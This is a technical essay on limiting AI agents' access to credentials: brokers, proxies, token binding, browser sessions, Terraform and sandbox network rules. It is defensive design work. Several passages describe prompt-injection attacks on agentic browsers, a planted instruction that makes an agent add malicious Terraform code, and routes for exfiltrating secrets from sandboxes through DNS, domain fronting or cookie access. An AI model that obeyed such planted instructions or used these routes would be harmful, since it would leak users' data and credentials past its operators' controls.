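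Hartman agrees that Model A isolates the credential best, but he prefers Model B for practical reasons. With A, every call makes an extra network hop, and the proxy can become a bottleneck when many agents use it. If the proxy stops, all the work that passes through it stops too. The proxy also has to parse each service's request and reply formats. With B, the broker has no further role after it issues the token. All the major cloud providers issue temporary credentials on a very large scale, so the method has a long track record.

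Two of these reasons are weaker than they look. A proxy that only inserts a key needs to know where the key goes in a request, and needs the full format only if it also filters operations. Model B depends on a single broker almost as much as Model A does when tokens expire very quickly. CB4A requires the broker to refuse all new tokens if its policy component, credential store or audit log is unavailable, and tokens can't be renewed. An agent with a 60-second token would therefore have to stop within a minute of a failure, while an agent with a one-hour token could continue for up to an hour.

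CB4A shortens the token's life and also checks each request before issuing a token. The agent must send a signed request that names the service, the action, the resource and how long it needs access, for example permission to post in one Slack channel for 60 seconds. One component of the broker checks the request against the agent's identity, the operator's policy and the agent's past behaviour. This component approves low-risk requests automatically, sends riskier ones to a person, and never has access to a credential. The agent also gives a reason for its request, but the broker must ignore it when deciding, because an attacker who controls the agent could write a persuasive one. A separate component holds the credentials and issues a token only when it receives a signed approval.

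Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* gives the example of an agent that looks after a company's cloud systems. It reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, opens a Jira ticket if something looks wrong and alerts staff on Slack. Normally the agent would hold four long-lived credentials, and an attacker who took it over could get all of them. With CB4A, the agent first asks for a token that can only read the AWS figures and expires after 60 seconds. An attacker who strikes at that point gets only this token, because the broker has not yet issued the other three.

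This is an improvement over four permanent keys, but Hartman doesn't compare it with a proxy, which would leave no service credential to copy. His example also understates what a hijacked agent can do. Querying the database is part of the agent's normal work, so if the attacker has it ask for a database token, the broker may well approve the request automatically. AWS has also long set a minimum of 15 minutes for sessions of this kind, so to get the 60-second limit, the broker would have to attach a policy that denies access after the first minute.

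### Token exchange

Model B works only if something can turn a broad or long-lived credential into a narrow, temporary one. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure each have their own way to do this, and GitHub has installation tokens. The general standard is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693.

Suppose an employee logs in through her company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, and asks an agent to read her work calendar. The login produces a token that identifies her to the agent platform, but the calendar service does not accept it. A program therefore sends the token to an authorisation server that the calendar service trusts, and specifies the service and the type of access it needs. The program can also include a second token that identifies the agent. The server checks that the tokens are genuine and that the employee may use the calendar.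 It then issues a new token that can only be used to read the calendar and expires after a few minutes. This token can record that the agent is acting for the employee, so the calendar's log can show both.

Token exchange can be used in either Model A or Model B. If the program that performs the exchange gives the new token to the agent, the result is B. If a proxy performs it and attaches the new token to the agent's request, the result is A, and the agent never receives the token. Token exchange is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer B.

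### Proof of possession

CB4A addresses token theft with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a 2023 standard (RFC 9449) for sender-constrained tokens. The agent generates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the issuer, which binds the token to that key by including its fingerprint. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement of what the request is, the address it is sent to and the time. The agent sends this statement with the token, and the service checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the fingerprint and that the statement matches the request. Someone who has stolen only the token cannot produce the signature, so the service rejects their requests.

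This protection fails if the service doesn't perform the check. The token then works as an ordinary bearer token, even if the agent signs every request.

DPoP also fails if the thief takes the private key, as Hartman acknowledges. This is a serious limitation for agents because CB4A has the agent generate the keys itself, so a malicious script that can read the token in the agent's sandbox may be able to read the private key too. DPoP is more useful when only the token leaks, for instance through a log that records request headers. The operator can keep the private key in a separate program outside the sandbox that signs for the agent, much as ssh-agent does, but then a program outside the sandbox again holds a secret for the agent.

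Hartman defines three levels of CB4A, and the most basic uses short-lived tokens without DPoP. An operator who builds only that level gives the agent bearer tokens that anyone can use until they expire. Hartman's statement in the SANS article that stolen tokens cannot be reused applies only to the second and third levels.

### The case for putting the proxy first

Christian Posta, whose company sells a gateway that works as a credential-holding proxy, replied to CB4A in July 2026 with *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*. He accepts most of Hartman's analysis but thinks Hartman has the order backward, and argues that Model A should come first for most enterprises today.

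He grants that Model B would work if every issuer bound its tokens to a key and every service checked the binding. But he says GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of OAuth tokens for online business software have no such check. With those credentials, Model B leaves a usable secret inside a system that strangers can influence. A short lifetime gives a thief less time to use the secret but doesn't stop it from leaking.

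His second objection concerns token exchange. A company's identity provider can confirm an employee's identity, but GitHub does not accept that confirmation in exchange for a token that lets the agent act as her on GitHub. Posta says the same of Slack, Salesforce and Jira. GitHub requires the employee herself to approve access in a browser. In Posta's gateway, the agent's first call to GitHub therefore fails and returns a link. When the employee opens the link and approves access, the gateway stores the resulting access and refresh tokens under her name and adds the access token to the agent's later requests.

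A newer standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), may remove the approval step. It lets the identity provider issue a signed statement about the employee, which the outside service exchanges for an access token under rules that the company's administrators set. Both sides must support the standard, and Posta says that few providers do so far. It still produces an access token, which some program has to store unless it repeats the process on every call.

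GitHub is a less convincing example for Hartman's case than he suggests. He is right that a company login cannot be exchanged for an employee's GitHub token. But a company can install a GitHub App and issue its agent one-hour installation tokens for chosen repositories. This is Model B, and Hartman lists it as such. The agent then acts as the app rather than the employee, which is often acceptable for a coding agent. Even when the agent must act as the employee, a broker could keep the six-month refresh token after she has approved the app and give the agent only the eight-hour access token. Eight hours would still give a thief a long time to use a stolen token.

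Posta does not say how many services check sender-constrained tokens, and his company benefits if readers agree with him. Some other vendors do agree. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* describes an agent that fetches its own token at runtime as "Smaller window, same failure." WorkOS repeats Posta's point about sender constraints, and in August 2026 it released a relay that adds credentials to agents' requests. But the first principle of Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* is that an agent should receive a sender-constrained credential that is made for one task and expires with it.

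### What the two sides disagree about

Hartman and Posta agree that an agent should never hold a long-lived key. Both want a trusted program to keep the key and apply a policy before it grants access. They would also both use a proxy for a service that cannot issue short-lived tokens, though for Hartman it is a fallback. Hartman also puts a proxy in front of services that don't support DPoP, so that the proxy can check the agent's signature before it adds the real credential.

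Applied strictly, this last rule would bring Hartman's position very close to Posta's. If Posta is right that hardly any services check sender-constrained tokens, the rule would require a proxy for nearly all of them. Much of the dispute is therefore about what services support today, which an operator can check in each service's documentation. The two may also have different services in mind. Hartman's examples of Model B are mostly cloud platforms, which have issued temporary credentials for years, while Posta's are business applications in which an agent acts for a particular employee.

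The remaining disagreement is about services that issue short-lived tokens but do not check who presents them, as GitHub does with installation tokens. Hartman is inconsistent about these tokens. He lists them as an example of Model B, but his rule about DPoP would put them behind a proxy. Posta would use a proxy because the agent would otherwise hold a secret that anyone could use.

Which answer is better depends on the token. If an installation token can only read one repository and expires within the hour, a thief can only copy that repository, so a proxy may not be worth adding unless the code is secret. If the token can administer the repository, a thief could add a deploy key, which is an SSH key for a single repository that has no fixed expiry. The thief could then keep access after the token expires, so Posta has the better argument in this case.

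### A test of narrow, bound grants

A broker can also check the binding if services will not. *Delegation Without Trust* (31 August 2026) describes such a broker and reports a series of attacks on it. Its two authors work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

In this design, each agent has a cryptographic identity that proves which running program it is. A token represents the user's permission. When one agent passes part of a job to another, the broker exchanges the token for a new one that covers only that part, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. The new token can never grant more rights than the old one. Every tool call goes through the broker. The broker, not the language model, decides whether to allow the call by checking the token and the identity of the agent presenting it.

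The broker was compared with a system that gives every agent one broad bearer credential and relies on the model to decide what to do. All four attacks tested succeeded against that system: misuse of valid access, token theft, an attempt to gain extra permissions, and takeover of a sub-agent (an agent to which another has passed part of its work). The broker blocked all four. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token or using a token after its parent had been revoked, and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens sent to it.

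A simulation then tested how much a hijacked sub-agent could do, using 2,000 random cases of one agent delegating work to another in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions every time with the broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

These numbers mostly confirm that the program works as designed. The broker signs its tokens with a secret key, so random forgeries would be expected to fail, and the 200,000 attempts mainly check for programming mistakes. The average of 1.5 is the size of the tasks in the simulation. If an operator delegated 500 actions, a hijacked agent would have 500 available. *Delegation Without Trust* treats as its main result the more general point that an agent's reach depends on the task it received and does not grow with the size of the system. The broker also cannot block misuse that stays within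 the grant.

In the one attack that succeeded, the attacker could present the victim agent's identity and so was able to use its stolen token. The paper reports this as an assumption of the design, because a bound token is only as secure as the identity it is bound to. DPoP has the same weakness when a thief takes the private key along with the token.

The broker is a demonstration of about 160 lines of Python, and its code is not public. The tests used no live language model or real outside service. Each action was represented by a tool name and a resource name, so the broker never had to work out what a real GitHub request would do. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is too short to include a trip across a network.

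The design can bind a token to one agent even if outside services don't support binding. The agent holds a short-lived grant that works only at the broker, and a program outside the sandbox must hold whatever credential GitHub or Slack accepts. This avoids Posta's objection that services do not check the binding, but every call has to pass through the broker, the drawback that led Hartman to prefer Model B.

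## Tool power

An agent's tools can limit what it does on a service more tightly than its credential's scope does. If an agent's only tool adds comments to GitHub issues, it can't delete a repository, even when the tool's token permits deletion. But an agent that can also run commands and read the token can bypass the tool and call GitHub directly. Keeping the token behind a proxy prevents this, which is a reason to use one even when theft is unlikely.

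### What makes a tool powerful

A tool is more powerful when it lets an agent take more kinds of action, when those actions are harder to undo, and when it is harder to write a simple rule that separates safe requests from harmful ones.

A function that fetches one support ticket by its number has little power. It accepts only a number, which its developer can check against the tickets the agent may see. It changes nothing on the service, but if the agent passes a customer's details to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure. A shell, the program behind a command line, accepts any text. It can delete files, or download a program and run it. An agent can also write the same action in many ways, so a rule against the delete command `rm` doesn't stop a Python script that deletes the same files. Anthropic acknowledges that permission rules for Claude Code's shell miss some forms of a command.

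Web services differ in how easily a proxy's rules can tell their requests apart. On GitHub, a request to delete a repository uses the HTTP method DELETE and the repository's path, so a proxy can recognise and refuse it. EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers, can take the name of the operation as a parameter. In AWS's example, a request to list servers has the path `/` and the parameter `Action=DescribeInstances`. A request to shut the servers down could have the same method and path, so a rule that checks only the method and path would treat the two requests alike.

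The table compares six common tools on these properties. The overall grade is a judgement and assumes the credential permits every request the tool can make.

| Tool | Range of actions | Can the owner undo them? | Can a simple rule sort requests? | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that reads one ticket | One kind of read | Nothing changes, but disclosure is permanent | Yes, by ticket number | Low |
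| Function that comments on a ticket | One kind of write | Mostly, unless someone has read it | Only by ticket, not by what the text reveals | Low to medium |
| General GitHub client | Everything the token permits | Often, but some deletions are final | Often, by method and path | High |
| Browser signed in to a website | Most of what the user can do there | Varies; a payment may be final | Rarely | High |
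| Terraform or a cloud command line | Creating, changing and destroying servers and databases | Often not | Only with rules written for each service | Very high |
| Shell on a production server | Anything its account may do | Often not | No | Very high |

### Where a browser keeps its credentials

A headless browser is a browser that runs without a visible window, under a program's control. Agents use one mainly for websites without a suitable API. Before login, the credential may be a password stored in the browser's profile, the folder that holds a user's settings, history and logins. During login, it is text in a form field. Afterwards, it is usually a session cookie, a value that the site gives the browser and the browser sends back with every request. Some sites instead keep a token in the browser's local storage.

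A proxy that adds a header cannot handle a browser login, because the browser sends the password in the body of a request, often with a one-time code. The site then replies with a session cookie, so the browser holds a working credential that did not come from the proxy. A proxy could replace a placeholder password in the body, and NVIDIA's OpenShell has a setting for rewriting credentials there, but the cookie would still reach the browser. To hide the cookie, the proxy would have to remove it from the reply, store it and add it to later requests. That would still fail on sites whose scripts need to read a token from local storage.

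The program that drives the browser can usually read all of this. Common automation programs control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which Google designed for developers who need full access to the pages they are debugging. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a member of the Chrome DevTools team, explains that a connected program can read every cookie, including those marked HttpOnly, which a web page's scripts can't read. The protocol has no password, so if someone starts Chrome with a remote debugging port, any process on the machine can look up the connection address and connect.

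An agent can get the cookies without writing a program. Playwright, a browser automation tool from Microsoft, has a command line that agents can use. Playwright's *Storage & Authentication* shows a `cookie-list` command that prints the value of an HttpOnly session cookie. Another command, `state-save`, writes the cookies and local storage to a file, and a browser that loads the file is immediately logged in. Playwright's documentation warns that someone could use such a file to impersonate the user.

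*Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) reports that attackers were also increasingly using remote debugging to extract cookies from Chrome. Since version 136, Chrome has therefore ignored the remote debugging switches for a user's default profile. Anyone who wants to use them must choose a separate data directory, which has its own encryption key. This protects the user's everyday logins, but not accounts signed in within the profile the agent controls.

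Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* describes a newer feature that lets a coding agent attach to the user's current session in their everyday profile without signing in again. The user has to turn the feature on and approve each connection, and the approval lapses when the tool disconnects. A separate profile remains the default, but an agent that attaches to the everyday session can access every site where the user is logged in.

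An attacker can exploit that access without copying a cookie. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks by the security company Trail of Bits on several browsers with built-in agents. In one attack, the user asks the agent to summarise a page that contains planted instructions. The agent follows them to another site where the user is logged in, finds the user's name, and opens a web address that contains it, such as `name.wikipedia.org`. The browser has to look up this address, and an attacker watching unencrypted lookups can read the name. The attack works because the browser automatically attaches the user's cookies to the agent's requests. Trail of Bits also stole contact names and parts of messages from an Instagram account by sending its owner a message with instructions for the agent. The company gives no success rates and doesn't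 name the products, so its attacks show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

### Giving a browser a login

One solution is to run the browser outside the sandbox. The agent sends it commands such as "open this page" or "click this button" and receives the page's text or a screenshot. The cookies stay in a process that the agent's code can't inspect.

This works only if the operations don't expose the cookies. An agent that controls the outside browser through the DevTools Protocol can request the cookies over that connection, as it could from a browser in its own sandbox. Playwright's MCP server has a tool that runs arbitrary Playwright code and optional tools that read cookies. The operator would have to turn all of these off, along with the tool that runs JavaScript on a page, which can read tokens in local storage. The agent may then struggle with pages where a short script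 would have helped. It can still misuse any signed-in account.

Another option is to keep the browser in the sandbox but give it a separate profile with limited accounts. For example, the operator could create an account in the company's accounting system that can view invoices but not pay them. The agent's code can still copy the session cookie, but a thief who gets it can only view invoices. The same limit applies to an attacker who steers the agent, whereas hiding the password or cookie would not impose that limit. But not every site offers such accounts, and many consumer sites give each customer one login with full rights.

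The separation needs a security boundary, which a separate data directory and Chrome process provide. A browser context, which resembles an incognito window, does not provide one. It has its own cookies but shares a process with the browser's other contexts, and the Chrome DevTools post warns that any program connected to the browser can attach to all of them. A separate profile can also accumulate logins, because Playwright's MCP server preserves them between sessions by default. Its `--isolated` option starts each session afresh.

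A password manager can instead fill in the login without showing it to the agent. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) announced such a feature from 1Password for agents that use headless browsers. The agent asks for a login, the user approves, and 1Password's extension in the agent's browser fills it in.

1Password gives more detail about a related product for Claude that runs on the user's Mac. Each new agent session needs a new approval. After approval, the desktop app sends the chosen login to the browser extension over an encrypted channel. The extension fills it in only on a page that matches the website saved with the login, and the agent stops reading the page while this happens. The extension then submits the form and checks whether the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before the agent resumes. The agent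 learns the username, the name of the saved item, its websites and whether the login worked.

1Password's extension keeps the password and one-time code from the agent, but the agent still acts inside the signed-in session. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk, along with the fact that scripts on the page can read what the extension submits. If the agent can also read cookies, it can copy the session cookie after sign-in. That is usually less serious than losing the password, because a session ends and many sites ask for the password again before allowing anyone to change it. The product also requires a person's approval, which makes it a poor fit for unattended overnight jobs.

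When an account can do serious harm, limiting what it can do is therefore the most valuable of these measures. A password manager also helps when the password must not leak, and an outside browser helps when the session must not leak.

Some browsing, such as reading public documentation, needs no login. The browser can still open any page and run its scripts, but a credential-holding proxy would add nothing because there is no credential for it to hold.

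A logged-out browser still needs isolation. A hostile page may exploit a flaw in the browser, and Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. A page may also get the browser logged in. In another Trail of Bits attack, a page made the agent open a login link for the attacker's account. The user could then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own. A fresh browser profile for each job would at least keep such a login from carrying over to the next.

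### Why signed requests need a different proxy

Infrastructure command lines are programs that manage servers, databases and networks. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, creates and changes this infrastructure to match a set of configuration files. `kubectl` controls Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, and each large cloud provider has its own command line. These programs usually read credentials from known places such as `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.kube/config`. Anthropic advises operators to keep such files out of the sandbox. Without those files, the program needs another way to authenticate.

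Overwriting a header works for many services, but not for Amazon Web Services (AWS), where a program signs each request instead of sending its secret key. AWS computes a signature from its own copy of the key and accepts the request if the two signatures match. The most common version of this scheme, Signature Version 4, works as follows for a request made on 30 August 2022 to list the EC2 servers in the `us-east-1` region.

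1. The program writes the request in a standard form. This contains the HTTP method, the path, the parameters in alphabetical order, chosen headers with a list of their names, and a hash of the body. A hash is a short value that changes if anything in the original changes.
2. The program hashes this text. It then writes a second text, the string to sign, which contains the algorithm's name, the time, the scope `20220830/us-east-1/ec2/aws4_request` and the hash.
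3. It derives a signing key from the secret key and uses it to compute the signature. Each step uses HMAC, a hash that takes a key as well as a message, so that nobody can compute the result without the key:

```
key 1       = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, "20220830")
key 2       = HMAC(key 1, "us-east-1")
key 3       = HMAC(key 2, "ec2")
signing key = HMAC(key 3, "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
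```

4. The program puts the signature in the authorisation header, together with the scope, the names of the signed headers and the access key ID, which identifies the key but isn't secret.

An AWS signature depends on the request, so a proxy can't supply it by inserting a fixed value. Replacing a placeholder with the secret key doesn't work either, because the key doesn't appear in the message. If the program in the sandbox signs with a placeholder key, AWS computes a different signature and refuses the request.

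The proxy therefore has to sign the request again. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* documentation describes a credential proxy that does this. The agent's program signs as usual, but with a placeholder key. The proxy reads the region and service from the credential scope, then replaces the signature with one computed from the real key. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes the same method for OpenShell, and Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* describes a gateway that recalculates signatures for requests signed with placeholder keys. The agent never receives a valid signature, because the proxy sends the signed request straight to the service.

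Signing a request again is harder than changing a header. To include the body in the signature, the proxy must receive the whole body before sending anything. OpenShell holds at most 10 MiB and refuses larger bodies in that mode. For big uploads, it can sign the headers alone, but then the signature doesn't protect the body. Some programs send a file in pieces and sign each piece, and neither OpenShell nor Varlock can reproduce those signatures. Varlock also blocks pre-signed URLs, which carry the signature in the address. An operator may have to reconfigure a program that uses these features to make it work behind a proxy.

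Kubernetes is easier because it can accept a bearer token. *Credential Bindings*, from the documentation for the Kubernetes tool Lens, describes a sandbox in which `kubectl` reads a made-up configuration file that contains no long-lived credential. The proxy obtains tokens that last 60 seconds and forwards each request under the agent's own name, so Kubernetes can apply permissions set for that agent instead of those of the person who started it.

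Putting a proxy in charge of credentials does not by itself make an agent's tools less powerful. A re-signing proxy can sign a request to delete a database as well as a request to list one. Varlock lets the operator restrict signing to chosen services and regions, but by default it signs for all of them. NVIDIA's example for Amazon's model service allows only requests that run a model, but its examples for file storage and temporary keys allow all requests.

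### Secrets in files and replies

A powerful tool can also show the agent credentials that the proxy never held. Terraform uses a state file to record everything it has created and determine what to change next time. HashiCorp's *Sensitive Data in State* warns that this record can include a database's initial password. Terraform stores local state files in plain text.

Marking a value as sensitive hides it on the screen when Terraform shows its planned changes, but HashiCorp says that Terraform still stores the value in the state and plan files, and that `terraform output` prints it in full with `-json` or `-raw`. Commands that Terraform runs can also print secrets into a log despite the mark, according to HashiCorp's *Preventing Exposure of Sensitive Environment Variables in HCP Terraform Runs*.

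Moving the state to a remote server removes the local file, but an agent allowed to run `terraform output` can still read the values. It is safer not to store them. Since version 1.10, Terraform has supported ephemeral values, which exist only while it runs. HashiCorp's *Use write-only arguments* describes how Terraform can generate a random password, give it to a new database and then discard it. Configurations that don't use these features still store their secrets in the state.

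The reply to a permitted command can contain a new credential. For example, when a program assumes a role, which is a set of permissions, AWS's STS service returns temporary keys made up of a key ID, a secret key and a session token. One of NVIDIA's examples lets the sandbox send any request to STS and has the proxy sign it. The agent could then request any role that the real key may assume, and STS would send working keys back into the sandbox.

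This can happen even when the proxy and AWS are both working correctly. Docker's proxy can search replies for certain secrets that a user has stored, but a proxy can't search for a key that didn't exist until the reply arrived. OpenShell can avoid the problem by having its gateway request the temporary keys and keep them outside the sandbox. An operator who does this should block the agent's own access to STS. Withdrawing the real key's permission to assume roles the agent doesn't need is better still, because AWS will then refuse the request even if the proxy lets it through.

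`kubectl` raises the same problem. It can print the passwords and tokens that a cluster stores for its applications if the agent's account has permission to read them, so even a read-only account can expose credentials.

### Limiting what a powerful tool can do

Hiding the key from an agent with such a tool prevents one kind of theft, but the agent can still destroy things and perhaps obtain other keys. The operator can limit the damage by running the tool outside the sandbox and offering the agent a few defined operations, or by narrowing the credential's scope.

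Narrowing a credential's scope is usually more dependable than limiting the agent to operations defined in the proxy, because the service enforces the scope even if the proxy has a bug or someone steals the credential. But a scope can only be as specific as the permissions the service offers. A payment service may let a key issue refunds without offering a way to cap them at €50. An operation defined in the proxy can include that cap, though someone has to write it and keep it working as the service changes.

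CapSeal, a system that Jin and colleagues published in April 2026, takes the idea of defined operations further than most products do. Its central program, the broker, holds the secrets. An agent first opens a session and asks for permission to perform a particular kind of action. If the operator's policy allows it, the broker issues a handle, a reference to that permission, which expires and can be used a limited number of times. The handle works only in that session. Each use also needs a new sequence number, a one-time value and a current timestamp, so a recorded request can't be reused.

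For HTTP, the permission names the method, host and path, and can also define the shape of the body. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the agent may only send POST requests to `/v1/chat/completions` on one host, with a body that fits a fixed description. The broker checks the size of the body and the headers, and rejects any authorisation header that the agent supplies. It adds the real key only if everything fits.

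The SSH operation is stricter. The permission covers one server and one user account. Each command must start with an approved prefix, and the permission limits how many arguments the agent can add and how much output it can receive. In the example, the limits are three arguments and 2,048 bytes. The broker also compares the server's key with one recorded in the permission, so an attacker can't substitute another machine with the same name. It then logs in and runs the command itself.

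A signing service such as `ssh-agent` can't restrict which commands an agent runs, though it would have been simpler to provide and also keeps the private key hidden. The signature in an SSH login only proves who is connecting. The client sends its commands later, so the service gives the same approval whether the agent goes on to list files or delete them. Jin and colleagues add that rules about where an agent may use such a service are hard to enforce. Their design does require changes to existing programs built around a forwarded signing service.

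The CapSeal experiments support only part of this design. They compared CapSeal with two systems that give the agent the secret directly, using scripted tests with fixed prompts. When a prompt asked for an HTTP key, both comparison systems revealed it every time and CapSeal never did. All three systems completed every legitimate request. But none of the three revealed an SSH key or allowed a request outside the permitted host, path or command, so those tests showed no advantage for CapSeal. The reported margin of error for requests outside these limits reaches 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials.

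The experiments show that CapSeal hides an HTTP key, which is expected because the agent never receives it. They don't show that its narrow operations prevent misuse, because the comparison systems, which lack them, did just as well. The argument for those operations is based on the design. A useful test would have included attacks that succeeded against the comparison systems.

The speed measurements are more informative. Jin and colleagues timed requests made directly, with CapSeal, and with their own simplified versions of two other defences, CaMeL and ClawKeeper. They measured 500 requests for each combination of system and protocol. Times are in milliseconds, and the slow request is the 95th percentile, so 95% of requests were at least as fast.

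| Protocol | System | Median | Slow request | Added to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | Direct | 0.160 | 0.201 | – |
| HTTP | CapSeal | 0.309 | 0.351 | 0.149 |
| HTTP | CaMeL-style | 0.392 | 0.457 | 0.232 |
| HTTP | ClawKeeper-style | 0.896 | 1.026 | 0.736 |
| SSH | Direct | 7.470 | 9.954 | – |
| SSH | CapSeal | 7.678 | 10.500 | 0.208 |
| SSH | CaMeL-style | 7.795 | 9.871 | 0.325 |
| SSH | ClawKeeper-style | 8.421 | 10.442 | 0.951 |

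CapSeal nearly doubled the time of an HTTP request, but only because the server was on the same machine, where a request takes almost no time. The 0.149 milliseconds it added would be hard to notice on a request that crosses the internet. For SSH, it added about 3%. That is small compared with the normal variation between requests, which is large enough that the CaMeL-style system appears faster than no defence among the slow requests.

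These figures measure little more than the time the broker's checks take. The HTTP and SSH servers were local, so an operator who runs the broker on another machine would have to add the network delay. The SSH connection was already open, so the times exclude key exchange and login. The ranking of the defences is also weak evidence, because Jin and colleagues compared their own system with their reconstructions of other people's.

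Other parts of CapSeal were still plans. Jin and colleagues did not test SSH on real remote hosts, and they left attacks through malicious tool descriptions to a later experiment. They describe running the broker in protected hardware, but the prototype does not include hardware-backed storage of secrets. CapSeal does not protect against an attacker with administrator rights on the broker's machine.

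### The loss of flexibility

The main objection to narrow operations is that people can't list every action an agent will need in advance, which is why they give it a browser or a command line. Trail of Bits recommends separate tools for separate services, such as one for Gmail, but concedes that this could require dozens of tools and would leave the agent less able to use an unfamiliar site. For browsers, it also proposes that an agent that has read content from one site may contact only that site, and an agent that has read content from several may contact none. Under this rule, an agent comparing prices couldn't visit a second shop after reading a page from the first.

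Ian Livingstone runs Keycard, which sells access control for agents. In Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*, he says developers must choose between agents they can't govern and agents too restricted to be valuable, and that his product removes this choice by granting access for each task. This narrows the credential's scope when the agent uses it, but someone still has to decide what access each task requires.

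Many agents can keep flexible tools without holding credentials. A coding agent needs a general shell to edit files, install packages and run tests, but most of that work requires no credential. The agent can keep the shell in its sandbox and open the pull request with a defined operation through the proxy. This restricts only what the agent can do on GitHub.

The objection is stronger when the authenticated work is exploratory. An agent investigating a failure in a company's cloud systems may need to inspect services that nobody anticipated. The operator can leave the command line general and narrow the credential, for instance to a role that can read performance figures and logs but not stored secrets. The operator can also add defined operations for common repairs, such as restarting a server. The agent won't be able to make unusual repairs alone, which is a reasonable limit when a mistake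 could shut down the company's systems.

### Terraform plan and apply

Terraform shows why the number of operations is a poor measure of safety. The command `terraform plan` previews changes, and `terraform apply` makes them. It seems natural to let an agent run `plan` freely and require a person's approval for `apply`.

HashiCorp's *Security model* treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write, because planning and applying can both run arbitrary code with access to the same variables, configuration and state. HashiCorp offers the separate plan permission to prevent accidents, not to stop an attacker. A configuration can include an `external` data source, which names a program that Terraform normally runs while planning. If a hidden instruction makes the agent add one, `terraform plan` can run the attacker's program with whatever cloud credentials Terraform has, and that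 program could delete a database before anyone sees the plan.

Moving Terraform outside the sandbox can make this worse. If a service offers only `plan` but accepts a configuration from the agent, the agent's code runs outside the sandbox, next to the credentials. Restricting the agent to a defined operation limits what it can do only if the operation's inputs can't contain code.

The operator could write the configuration and let the agent choose only values such as the number of servers. Planning would then be much safer than applying, because the agent couldn't add a program. If the agent has to write the configuration, a person or an automatic check should examine it before `plan` runs, and Terraform should run in its own sandbox with a credential that can read the infrastructure but not change it. The state may still contain passwords. The credential that can make changes should be available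 only to `apply`, after a person has reviewed both the configuration and the plan.

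## Network reach

Network reach is the set of destinations that code in the agent's sandbox can contact and the operations it can perform there. It is often much wider than the job requires. An agent that only needs to read GitHub issues may run in a sandbox where any script can connect to any server on the internet. Network reach limits where code can send a stolen key and determines whether the agent's requests must go through the credential-holding proxy.

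### Four levels

An operator can give a sandbox no network, a list of permitted methods and paths, a list of permitted hosts, or the open internet.

Code in a sandbox with no other network access can still send data out through DNS, the system that turns host names into addresses. The name being looked up can contain data, and a DNS resolver usually forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, lists a resolver left on in an otherwise disconnected sandbox among the ways that contained code can communicate. Tuttle is describing a product of his own company, Vercel, whose firewall checks lookups against the same list of domains as connections. With Docker's `--network none` setting, which Anthropic recommends for hardened containers, lookups fail. Cloudflare's sandboxes still allow lookups when the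 operator turns internet access off, but only through Cloudflare's own DNS servers. That stops code from sending data straight to a DNS server of its choice, but data may still leave inside the names.

A proxy or firewall can enforce a list of permitted hosts without decrypting traffic. A program that uses a proxy asks it for a tunnel to a named host. A firewall that intercepts the connection can read the host name at the start of the TLS handshake, where it usually travels unencrypted. In both cases, the client supplies the name, and the client may be running an attacker's code. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns of domain fronting, in which a program gives a permitted name where the proxy can read it and a different name inside the encrypted request. If one content delivery network serves both sites, it may send the request to the second. Some of these networks reject such mismatches, but a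 proxy that doesn't decrypt the request can't detect them.

Blocking a range of addresses doesn't always block host names that lead to addresses in that range. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy*, the documentation for the sandboxes that LangChain sells alongside its agent framework, explains that each list entry applies to the destination as the program wrote it. Vercel's firewall checks both the name and the address.

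Enforcing rules on methods and paths requires a program that can read the request, which means TLS termination or a custom tool. Even these rules can be too coarse. A git push has the same method and path whichever branch it changes, because the branch's name is in the body. The git proxy in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore inspects the push itself to check that it goes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the token.

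Open internet access requires no network rule. Adding a blocklist changes little, because everything not on it stays reachable. LangChain warns that a blocklist that names one host leaves every other host name open on every port.

### One job at each level

Suppose an agent needs to read the issues in the GitHub repository `acme/shop` but must not create repositories, and the only available token permits both. The table shows what the operator would write at each level.

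| Level | Rule | Can it read the issues? | Can it create a repository? | Where can it send data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | None; another program copies the issues into the sandbox | Yes, from the copy | No | Nowhere over the network |
| Methods and paths | Allow `GET` on `api.github.com/repos/acme/shop/issues` | Yes | No, the proxy refuses | Only to GitHub, inside a permitted read |
| Hosts | Allow `api.github.com` on port 443 | Yes | Yes | Anywhere on GitHub that accepts it |
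| Open internet | None | Yes | Yes | Anywhere |

If the token could only read issues, GitHub would refuse to create the repository at every level of network rule. A host rule would then be enough to prevent that action, but it would not stop data from leaving.

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates nearly the same case with OpenShell. At first, the sandbox has no policy, and the proxy refuses to connect to `api.github.com`. The operator then applies a policy that lets one program, `curl`, make read requests to that host. A GET request succeeds, but a POST request to open an issue fails with an error, and the log records its method and path. GitHub's API also uses POST to create a repository, so the policy would block that too.

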